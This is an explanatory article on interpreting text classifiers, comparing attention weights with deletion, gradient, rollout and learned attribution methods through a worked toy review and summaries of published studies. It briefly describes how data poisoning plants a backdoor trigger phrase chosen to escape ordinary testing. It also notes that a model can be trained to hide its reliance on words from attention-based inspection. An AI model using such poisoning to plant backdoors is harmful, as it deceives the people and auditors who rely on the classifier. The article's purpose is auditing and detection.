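# Attention, attribution and the search for phrases that trigger a text classifier

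## What does it mean for a phrase to trigger a classifier's decision?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort reviews into positive and negative, or social media posts into acceptable and toxic. Many are neural networks, whose rules nobody writes by hand. Instead, developers collect texts with known labels, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The result is often accurate but hard to inspect, because the rule is encoded in millions or billions of parameters instead of sentences a person could check.

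A neural network trained to classify text may base its decision on a few words, some of which it may be wrong to rely on. If a phrase makes a spam filter accept a message, a spammer who finds that phrase can get past the filter by including it. Researchers have therefore built methods that trace a single decision back to particular words, and others that search for phrases that push a classifier towards one answer in any text where they appear.

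### From text to a score

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Neural networks compute with numbers, so the network looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. It then revises these vectors in one or more layers, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is called that token's hidden state, or learned representation. In most networks, the hidden state for "good" in "not good" differs from the one in "very good", so a finding about a position in the text is not automatically a finding about the word there.

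The last step turns the hidden states into an output score called the logit. A classifier with two categories needs only one logit. It labels a review positive if the logit is above zero and negative if it is below, and a logit further from zero means a stronger prediction. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) converts the logit into the probability that the review is positive. A classifier with more than two categories computes one logit for each and picks the category with the highest.

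*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score the parts of an input, takes the logit as the quantity to explain. The label would be a poor choice because it stays the same until the logit crosses zero. The probability is less obviously flawed, but equal changes in the logit can change it by very different amounts. Raising the logit from −1 to 0 raises the probability of "positive" from 27 to 50 percent, while raising it from −6 to −5 raises the probability only from about 0.2 to 0.7 percent.

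### Attention as a weighted average

A text has one hidden state per token, but the classifier must produce a single score. A simple solution is to average the hidden states, which gives every position equal weight. Attention is an average with unequal weights, and the network learns how to set them during training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) brought a simple form of attention to text classification in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. Their network learns one extra vector, the query, which they compare to asking every word the same fixed question, "what is the informative word".

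In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) give a simplified version whose arithmetic is easy to follow. Here hⱼ is the hidden state at position j, V is the query, and W is the weights of the output layer.

1. The network scores each position by comparing its hidden state with the query: aⱼ = hⱼ·V / λ. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and λ is a constant that keeps the scores in a reasonable range.
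2. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights: αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ). Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. These are the attention weights.
3. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results: h = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ.
4. The output layer turns that sum into the logit: s = h·W.

Steps 3 and 4 involve only multiplication and addition, so their order does not matter. We can apply the output layer to each hidden state first, which gives each token a value sⱼ = hⱼ·W, and then take the weighted average, s = Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ. Each token then has a weight αⱼ, which is its share of the average, and a value sⱼ, which is how far and in which direction it would push the logit if it had all the weight.

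A toy classifier shows the two numbers at work. Its input is a very short film review, "lovely acting 3/10", cut into three tokens. (Real software would probably split "3/10" further.)

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0 | 0.2 | +1 |
| acting | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3/10 | 0.41 | 0.3 | −4 |

The logit is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−4) = −1.0. This is below zero, so the classifier labels the review negative, with a probability of about 73 percent.

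Softmax makes every weight relative, so if the reviewer adds a fourth word with a high score, the weights of the other three shrink even if their scores stay the same. Sun and Lu therefore treat the score as the absolute measure of a token's importance and the weight as a measure that holds only within one text. A word's weight also depends on its context. In the network that Yang and colleagues trained on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the weight on "good" ranged from 0 to 1. It tended to be low in one-star reviews, where the word often appears in phrases like "not good", and it rose with the star rating.

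Yang and colleagues also ran their network with equal weights everywhere. Compared with this version, the learned weights improved accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points across six datasets. The gain is real but modest, which suggests that much of the network's accuracy comes from the earlier step of computing the hidden states.

This design is still in use. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) describes a classifier for video game reviews that places one attention layer of this kind on top of a recurrent network, which processes text token by token. The paper states that the layer makes the model easier to interpret.

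### What changes in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, use the same operation many times. The toy classifier has one query and therefore one list of weights, but in a transformer every position produces its own query, so a text of three tokens gives a three-by-three table of weights. Each layer computes several such tables in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned way of forming queries, scores and values. The smaller version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that much of the research on classifiers has used, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of weights for every text.

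No single list of attention weights in a transformer is also as directly connected to the output as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 are in the toy classifier, where the weighted average leads straight to the logit. In a transformer, the result of each attention step is added to the existing hidden state, goes through further computation that is not a simple sum, and feeds into the next layer. By the upper layers, each position holds a mixture of the whole text. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of the ways transformers fail, note that attention weights grow more diffuse with depth, which makes it hard to trace an output back to particular input tokens.

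### Cues, shortcuts and triggers

A cue is any feature of a text that a classifier uses, whether or not it should. For example, "delicious" is a reasonable cue for a network that rates restaurant reviews. Cues can also be features other than phrases, such as the length of a text or the number of words two sentences share.

A phrase triggers a classifier's decision only if the classifier uses it, and a pattern in the training data does not establish that. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give an example from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that human annotators labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with the label "contradiction", meaning that the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present. This does not show whether a network trained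 on MNLI relies on "never". Another pattern in the data, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01, yet neither of the two networks they tested depended on it.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but shouldn't be expected to do so elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more demanding conditions. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a classifier had come to treat the exclamation mark as a sign of a toxic tweet. Ordinary training encourages shortcuts because it minimises the average error over all examples, and the model can lower that error by using any correlation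 that helps it predict the label.

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the intended task. A written "3/10" is excellent evidence that a reviewer disliked a film. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count such ratings as an artifact only because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from prose, presumably prose that does not state the rating. *Seeing stars*, an early paper on rating prediction, took the same view in practice, using an automatic filter to remove explicit ratings from film reviews before predicting them. For a website that only wants its reviews sorted, the rating may be the best cue available, although the same characters can mean something else, as in "part 3/10 of a wonderful series".

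A triggering phrase is a word or phrase whose presence pushes the model towards a particular output. Showing that a phrase has this effect requires a second text for comparison. Researchers usually create one through a counterfactual edit, changing one cue and leaving the rest of the text as it was, and then run the classifier again. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) includes a glowing film review that a transformer classified as negative after "7/10" was changed to "4/10".

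Whether a phrase triggers a decision can depend heavily on how the phrase is edited in the test. On film reviews that contained ratings, Pezeshkpour and colleagues flipped 9 percent of decisions by deleting the rating and 38 percent by replacing it with the opposite extreme. A claim that "7/10" triggers a positive decision is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative. A phrase can also influence the logit without changing the decision. The same phrase can move the logit by the same amount in two reviews and reverse the decision only in the one whose logit was already close to zero.

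A planted trigger is a triggering phrase that someone deliberately puts into a model through its training data. Suppose an attacker adds several hundred reviews to a training set, all containing the words "under a paper moon" and labelled positive. The trained classifier may then have a backdoor, meaning that it classifies any review with those words as positive but handles every other text normally.

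Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, did something close to this for measurement. They inserted tokens linked to a class before small words such as "the" and "of". The token matched the label with 70 percent probability in one half of the training data and 90 percent in the other, and they reversed the link in the test data. This differs from an attack mostly in how common the token is. Their tokens appeared throughout the dataset, whereas an attacker wants a phrase that ordinary writers never use, so that ordinary testing never triggers the attack.

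### Where the network looks, what changes the output, what convinces people

Someone who asks why the toy classifier called the review negative could be asking any of three questions, and people discussing classifiers often don't distinguish between them.

One question is where the network "looks", a metaphor for how its attention weights are distributed. For the toy classifier, these weights are exactly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and finding them takes no extra computation.

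Another is what would change the output. Here somebody has to intervene, for instance by turning "3/10" into "9/10" and recomputing the logit.

People differ in what they accept as a good reason for a classifier's decision. A casual reader will accept the phrase "3/10" at once, but a developer who wanted the classifier to judge the prose will not.

The confusion usually starts with a picture that colours each word by its attention weight. Viewers see colour on sensible words and conclude that those words produced the decision. Yang and colleagues published such pictures, with strong weights on "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible", to support the view that their network picks out informative words. The pictures show that the weights fell on reasonable words, but they don't show what the network would have done without those words. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights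 can show that at all.

Attention is only one source of attribution, or salience, scores, which are meant to express how much each token contributed to a decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes an attribution as a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ), with one number for each of the n tokens. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading these numbers as the results of an experiment. According to them, most attribution methods measure an association relative to some chosen reference input, and the scores describe the effect of changing a word only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

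### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be judged on its faithfulness or its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The judge would have been better off with no explanation, because the plausible one doesn't raise the doubts that an obviously bad one would.

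Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation is right or whether it helps them. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the inner workings of a network, since if they understood those workings they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the output when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. Sun accordingly lists usefulness to the user separately from faithfulness and plausibility.

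Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two disagree. In practice, a method should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its purpose, given the model and the kind of text.

Judging highlights by their plausibility can hinder the search for triggering phrases. A highlight on "delicious" is plausible, but an auditor learns nothing new from it. A highlight on an exclamation mark, or on a stray phrase about a paper moon, looks like a fault in the method. Some such highlights are noise, but others may be evidence of a shortcut or a backdoor, and an auditor who discards them all will lose that evidence.

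## Do attention weights show which words the model used?

Attention weights do not show which words the toy classifier used. The highest weight is on "acting", the only word that adds nothing to the logit, while "3/10" has a smaller weight and adds −1.2. A picture of the attention weights would therefore give "acting" the strongest colour.

Although "acting" adds nothing to the logit, it takes up half the weight and so pulls the average towards zero. If we delete it and the other two hidden states stay as they were, softmax divides the whole weight between the two remaining tokens, with 0.4 for "lovely" and 0.6 for "3/10", and the logit falls from −1.0 to −2.0.

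| Token | Attention weight | Contribution to the logit | Logit after deleting the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.2 | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| acting | 0.5 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 3/10 | 0.3 | −1.2 | +0.3 |

Each column puts the three words in a different order of importance. Only the deletion of "3/10" changes the label.

### Comparing attention with other measures

The toy classifier shows that a word's attention weight can differ from its contribution. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) investigated whether this also happens in trained networks, and their answer started a long dispute. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a decision, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

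They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes slightly, and the change in output when the word is deleted. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Most of their results are for BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read the text in both directions, so every hidden state can carry information from the whole text. For these networks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and label. For attention and deletion, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

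Jain and Wallace also tried a much simpler network that computes each hidden state from a single word. The agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that agreement was lower for the BiLSTM because its hidden states mix information from different words.

A low τ between two rankings does not show which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or deletion as the truth, and other attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Kendall's τ also counts the order of words that hardly matter, which can lower it. Jain and Wallace conceded this, but pointed out that the same noise affects the comparison between gradients and deletion, where agreement was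 still considerably higher than between either method and attention.

### Changing the weights

For the other half of their argument, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights directly. They first randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the output barely changed, even when one word originally had a large weight. One negative film review had a high weight on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time", and the median change in its output was 0.006.

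They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output probability within 0.01. For many texts, they found weights almost as different as the distance measure allows. In the review above, the new weights would lead a reader to conclude that the word "was" had produced the decision.

The results were different on one dataset, where the task was to recognise diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the network had classified a patient as diabetic, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that indicate diabetes very reliably.

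The toy classifier's three weights can be arranged in six orders, which give logits between −1.8 and −0.3, so no shuffle changes the label. New weights of 0.6 for "lovely", 0 for "acting" and 0.4 for "3/10" give a logit of exactly −1.0 again. Yet deleting "3/10" reverses the decision, so an output that barely reacts to the weights may still depend heavily on a word. The experiments above show that many sets of weights fit the same output, so nobody can infer from a picture of the weights that the network decided as it did because it attended to those words.

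Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation tests convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that attention weights can't be set freely because a trained component computes them from the hidden states, a connection Jain and Wallace had cut. Jain and Wallace had also searched separately for each text. An average IMDb film review has 179 tokens in their data, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reach a single number, and its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention may provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

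Their own version of the test was stricter. They trained a complete second network to reproduce the first one's outputs while moving its attention elsewhere, so a single way of assigning attention had to work for every text. On IMDb, such a network had clearly different weights but reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) Alternative weights therefore exist even under the stricter test, but on most datasets, moving the second network's attention as far as the text-by-text search had moved it disturbed the outputs. The exception was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short sentences from film reviews, where attention could move almost anywhere without disturbing the outputs.

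Later work suggests that this freedom depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to train such networks. The attempt produced different attention weights for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention weights may therefore be least tied to the output in classifiers.

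Developers can also train a model to give little attention to words it relies on, so a word with a low weight may still affect the model's output.

### Removing weights and counting changed decisions

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an intervention closer to the last column of the table above. They set an attention weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1 again, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten categories.

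Several of these networks followed the design of Yang and colleagues, which weighs the words within each sentence and then the sentences within the document. Serrano and Smith intervened on the sentence weights and found that removing the most attended sentence nearly always moved the output more than removing a random one. But in roughly 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the decision. In about 8 to 12 percent, only the removal of the most attended sentence changed it, and the reverse was rare.

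High attention is therefore a real but weak sign of importance in these networks. The many unchanged decisions are harder to interpret. If three sentences in a question each make it obvious that the topic is sport, removing any one of them does not change the decision, even if the classifier used all three.

Because of such repetition, Serrano and Smith also removed weights one after another until the decision changed. With a good ranking of the weights, this should take few removals. Ranking by attention weight did better than a random order but worse than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every network that mixed information between positions, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient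 or better, which fits the contrast Jain and Wallace found between BiLSTMs and simpler networks.

The toy classifier shows the gradient's advantage. If we change the weight αⱼ slightly and hold everything else fixed, the logit changes at the rate sⱼ, the token's value. The gradient is therefore sⱼ, which the attention weight leaves out, and multiplying the weight by the gradient gives the contribution αⱼsⱼ. Serrano and Smith also tried this product, and it often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone.

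Even with the better rankings, a large share of the weights often had to be removed before the decision changed. In networks that attended directly to hundreds of words, the decision often didn't change until the removals reached words with tiny weights. For these networks, a picture that highlights the five most attended words can be badly incomplete, even if those words look sensible.

### Why attention often falls on telling words

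Pictures of attention look sensible too often for this to be an accident. To measure how much information the weights carry, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights that a BiLSTM had computed for each text and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On IMDb, the simpler network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights. On the diabetes task, the three scores were 0.404, 0.699 and 0.753. Weights from the networks trained to attend elsewhere usually worked poorly, scoring 0.700 on IMDb.

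So ordinary training does put attention on words that help predict the label. This shows a link between the words and the labels, but it does not establish that the BiLSTM based its own decisions on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found datasets on which attention was barely needed. When they fixed all attention weights to be equal, the score for sorting news articles into world and business news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They stopped using that dataset because, they argued, attention cannot explain a decision if the network does not need it.

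*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes attention as learning to focus on informative words in two stages. At first the weights are nearly equal, and the network learns which words tend to occur with which label. In the toy classifier, "delicious" would acquire a positive value and "terrible" a negative one. Attention moves towards the words whose values help predict the label only in the second stage.

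The formula for the logit shows why the values have to come first. If we change the score aⱼ of one token slightly, softmax takes a little weight from all the others, and the logit changes at the rate

∂s/∂aⱼ = αⱼ(sⱼ − s).

The bracket is the difference between the token's value and the current average. While all the values are similar, it is close to zero and training hardly changes the scores. Once they differ, training on a text labelled positive raises the scores of tokens with above-average values, and training on a text labelled negative raises the scores of tokens with below-average values. Sun and Lu derive the same factor in their analysis of how the scores develop.

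Suppose the toy review is a training example with the label "negative". The rates are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for "lovely", 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "acting" and 0.3 × (−3) = −0.9 for "3/10". A training step that lowers the logit therefore reduces the scores of "lovely" and "acting" and increases the score of "3/10". More training on such reviews would tend to correct the misleading picture from the start of this section. The calculation assumes that training can adjust each score independently, but in a real network one set of parameters produces all the scores, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge.

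To test their account, Snell and colleagues trained networks whose attention weights stayed equal throughout and recorded how strongly each word's value favoured the correct label. They then compared these values with the attention in normally trained networks. On IMDb, the most attended word was among the top 5 percent by value in 53 percent of cases. On the Stanford sentences, it was in 20 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent expected by chance. Attention tends to follow values that the network can learn without it, but there are many exceptions.

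A model can be just as accurate when its attention weights don't single out any word, because the logit depends only on the products of weights and values. If each token in the toy review instead has a weight of one third and the values are changed to +0.6, 0 and −3.6, the contributions are still +0.2, 0 and −1.2, and the logit is still −1.0.

Sun and Lu observed something similar in trained networks when they varied λ, the constant that divides the scores. With λ at 10, words typical of positive or negative sentences generally received higher scores than neutral words. With λ at 100, positive words received lower scores than neutral ones, and all the weights were close to equal, so the network relied on the values to separate the classes. Accuracy on the Stanford sentences was still 81.2 percent, compared with 82.2 percent with λ at 10. Accuracy alone would therefore give no reason to trust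 the attention weights less in the second network.

### Tracing attention through a transformer

The networks in these experiments have an attention layer directly before the output. In a transformer, the upper hidden states mix information from the whole text. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020, which tries to undo this mixing by tracing the attention weights back to the input.

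1. For each layer l, average the tables of attention weights from all its heads into one table, Aₗ.
2. To account for the existing hidden state, which each attention step only adds to, mix the table with the identity table I, in which every position gives all its weight to itself: Ãₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I.
3. Multiply the tables of all L layers: R = Ã_L · Ã_{L−1} · … · Ã₁.

The entry in row i and column j of R is the share of position i's final-layer representation that rollout traces back to token j.

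For example, a two-layer transformer might classify the text "not good" using the output at the position of "good". In the first layer, that position gives 0.6 of its attention to "not" and 0.4 to itself, which become 0.3 and 0.7 after step 2. In the second layer, it gives 0.2 to "not" and 0.8 to itself, which become 0.1 and 0.9. If "not" attends only to itself, rollout assigns it 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The last layer's table alone shows 0.2, because most of the information about "not" had already moved to the position of "good" in the first layer.

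Rollout corrects for the mixing of positions but still has the problem seen in the toy classifier, because it multiplies attention weights together without accounting for what each position passes on. It also leaves out the computation between attention layers, fixes the share of the old hidden state at one half, and averages heads as though they all contributed about equally.

Recent work on language models suggests that this last assumption is often wrong. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for inspecting individual heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model. One early head had three unrelated jobs. It connected the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". It also connected the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and linked line breaks to earlier ones, which helps the model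 track line length. Knowing one of these jobs would not help to interpret a high weight in a text where the head was doing another.

A second head often attended to the item that did not belong. It was tested on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country. When one of the cities was foreign, the country's name attended more to that city than to any of the others 98 percent of the time. A reader who took high attention as a sign that a city supported the statement would have been wrong.

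Luger and colleagues found a case of mixing in the same head. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They traced the effect to an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and added information about Zambia to the hidden state at "a". The later head was responding to that information, although its high weight on "a" would look like noise to someone who saw only the words.

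### Attention sinks

Many language models also give a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the first token receives an average weight of 0.71, but its average contribution to the output of the attention layers is only 0.14.

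The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to collect from a text. If the first token has a very small value vector, the head can put its weight there and pass on almost nothing. "Acting" works in much the same way in the toy classifier, where it gets half the weight but has a value of zero.

Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks do more than absorb spare attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector that the first token passes on tends to point slightly against the vectors of the other tokens, so it cancels part of what they add. When the researchers gradually shrank the first token's vector to zero in the layers with sinks, the model's predictions grew steadily worse. This should have done little harm if the vector were only a placeholder. A sink can therefore affect the output without supplying any information about the text.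 An auditor looking for triggering phrases would still want to set the sink aside, because its high weight has little to do with the word in that position.

### Weighting attention by what it passes on

Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights extend the third column of the table at the start of this section to transformers. In place of a single value, each position j passes on a vector vⱼ, and the output oᵢ at position i is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight αᵢⱼ. The contribution weight is the part of the output that comes from position j, measured in the direction of the output:

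cᵢⱼ = ⟨oᵢ, αᵢⱼvⱼ⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖² = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ).

The angle brackets stand for the dot product and the double bars for the length of a vector. The right-hand side multiplies the attention weight by the vector's length relative to the output's length and by its alignment with the output. The alignment is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights add up to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. If we treat the toy classifier's logit as the output, "3/10" has a contribution weight of 1.2, "acting" has 0 and "lovely" has −0.2 because it counts against the decision.

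In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone account for 45 percent of the variation in contribution weights for tokens after the first, and adding alignment raises this to 83 percent. For the first token, attention alone accounts for only 8 percent.

Cunningham and Cirone tested contribution weights in four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. In every layer, they ranked the tokens by their average contribution to later positions. For the comprehensiveness test, they set the vectors passed on by the top-ranked share to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text. For the sufficiency test, they did the same with the lowest-ranked share, which should do little damage if the ranking is good. On a set of school mathematics problems, contribution weights gave better results than raw attention in both tests, for every model and every removal rate. They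 also gave better results than attention multiplied by the length of the vector, which ignores the vector's direction.

The researchers protected the sinks from removal in this comparison. Without this protection, removing the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing tokens by contribution weight degraded them more gradually.

The test somewhat favours the new measure, because setting vⱼ to zero removes exactly αᵢⱼvⱼ from the layer's output, and the contribution weight is computed from that same quantity. The experiment still indicates that large contributions within a layer matter for the model's final predictions, which had been an open question. It does not show that the measure finds the words behind a classifier's decision, because it removed vectors inside language models rather than words from the text, and a vector at the position of "a"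 can carry information about Zambia.

Another repair uses gradients to connect each weight to the final output. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight, keep only positive gradients, and average the results over all heads and layers. They then divide the credit among the tokens with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. For the toy classifier, weight times gradient would again give the contribution αⱼsⱼ. Dropping the negative gradients hides words that push against the class being explained. To explain a positive score for the toy review, the method would highlight "lovely" and omit "3/10".

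### Learning attributions from attention patterns

All these methods combine attention weights by a fixed formula. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, instead trains a small second network, ExpNet, to combine them. ExpNet works on classifiers built from BERT, which put a special classification token before every text and predict the label from that token's last hidden state. For each ordinary token, ExpNet receives two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in the last layer, one from the classification token to the ordinary token and one in the opposite direction. It uses these 24 weights to estimate the probability that a person would mark the token as a reason for the label.

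Mihaila used three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising ungrammatical sentences and detecting hate speech. Human annotators had marked the relevant words in the hate-speech data. For the other two tasks, a language model marked the training texts and people marked the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The F1 scores below measure agreement with the human marks.

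| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet has the highest score on every task, even on tasks with no marked examples in its training data. Some of its lead may come from the scoring, because the established methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens in every text (three in film reviews, for example), while ExpNet could mark every token it classified as relevant. Some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech when scored only on how well they ranked the tokens. Oddly, random guessing beat every established method on grammar, which suggests that this comparison is a poor measure of their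 quality.

Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, so rollout's poor score on film reviews and ExpNet's good one do not show how faithful either method is to BERT. Mihaila defends using agreement with annotators by arguing that deletion tests have problems too, such as producing texts unlike any the classifier has seen. Agreement with people may be enough for a user who wants a readable justification.

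ExpNet is poorly suited to finding shortcuts because its training counted a highlight on any unmarked word as an error, even when BERT relied on that word.

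## How do gradients, deletions and surrogate models assign credit to words?

Attention weights come from one step inside the network. Most other attribution methods measure how the output changes when the input changes. These methods differ mainly in how large the input change is and in what replaces a missing word.

We can compare these methods by hand if we give the toy classifier simple hidden states. Suppose each state consists of two numbers, the token's value and its score: (1, 0) for "lovely", (0, 0.92) for "acting" and (−4, 0.41) for "3/10". The output layer uses the first number, the query uses the second, and λ is 1. The attention weights are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the logit −1.0.

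### Deletion

The most direct method is to remove a word, run the classifier again and subtract the new logit from the old one:

Dⱼ = s(x) − s(x without word j).

This gives +0.5 for "lovely", +1.0 for "acting" and −1.286 for "3/10". The scores add up to +0.214, so they are not shares of the logit.

"Acting" scores +1.0 despite its value of 0 because it takes up half the weight and so dilutes the other words. Without word j, the average of the remaining values is (s − αⱼsⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ), and subtracting this from s gives

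Dⱼ = αⱼ(sⱼ − s) / (1 − αⱼ).

A word therefore has an effect whenever its value differs from the average of the text. In a long review, most words have small weights, so this effect is usually tiny.

The result also depends on how we remove a word. If we keep each word and its attention weight but set its value to zero, the effects are αⱼsⱼ, or +0.2, 0 and −1.2. Now "acting" has no effect, and the scores add up to the logit.

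Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied deletion to recurrent networks trained on the Stanford sentences. They measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label c. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means the word helped, the importance of a word w is the average, over the texts that contain it, of

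[log P(c | x) − log P(c | x without w)] / |log P(c | x)|.

"Masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM but only 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. Li and colleagues took such gaps as evidence that LSTMs focus better on words that express sentiment. Part of the gap may come from the formula, which divides by log P(c | x). When a network is almost certain of a label, that value is close to zero, so the scores become very large.

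Negative scores helped find mistakes. In the very positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" scored −0.82, meaning the network did better without it. Other words with negative scores appeared in ironic or hypothetical phrases, such as "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this".

Deleting one word at a time can miss words that duplicate each other. Serrano and Smith had the same problem when they removed attention weights. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional word in the text, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose which words to remove.

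Simple deletion runs the classifier once on the original text and once for each deleted word, or 180 times for an average IMDb review of 179 tokens. It also produces broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may react to the damage instead of the missing word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the text at its original length and lets the token being tested take any value in the vocabulary, so only the information carried by the original token is lost.

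### Gradients

Gradients take far less computation than deletion, because one backward pass through the network gives them for every token. In practice, researchers take the gradient at the embedding, the vector that the network looks up for each token. In the toy classifier, we can take it at the hidden state.

A hidden state affects the logit through both its value and its score, so its gradient has two parts:

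∇ⱼs = αⱼW + αⱼ(sⱼ − s)V / λ.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive the same two parts for a classifier with one attention layer and several heads. For the toy review, the gradients are (0.2, 0.4) for "lovely", (0.5, 0.5) for "acting" and (0.3, −0.9) for "3/10".

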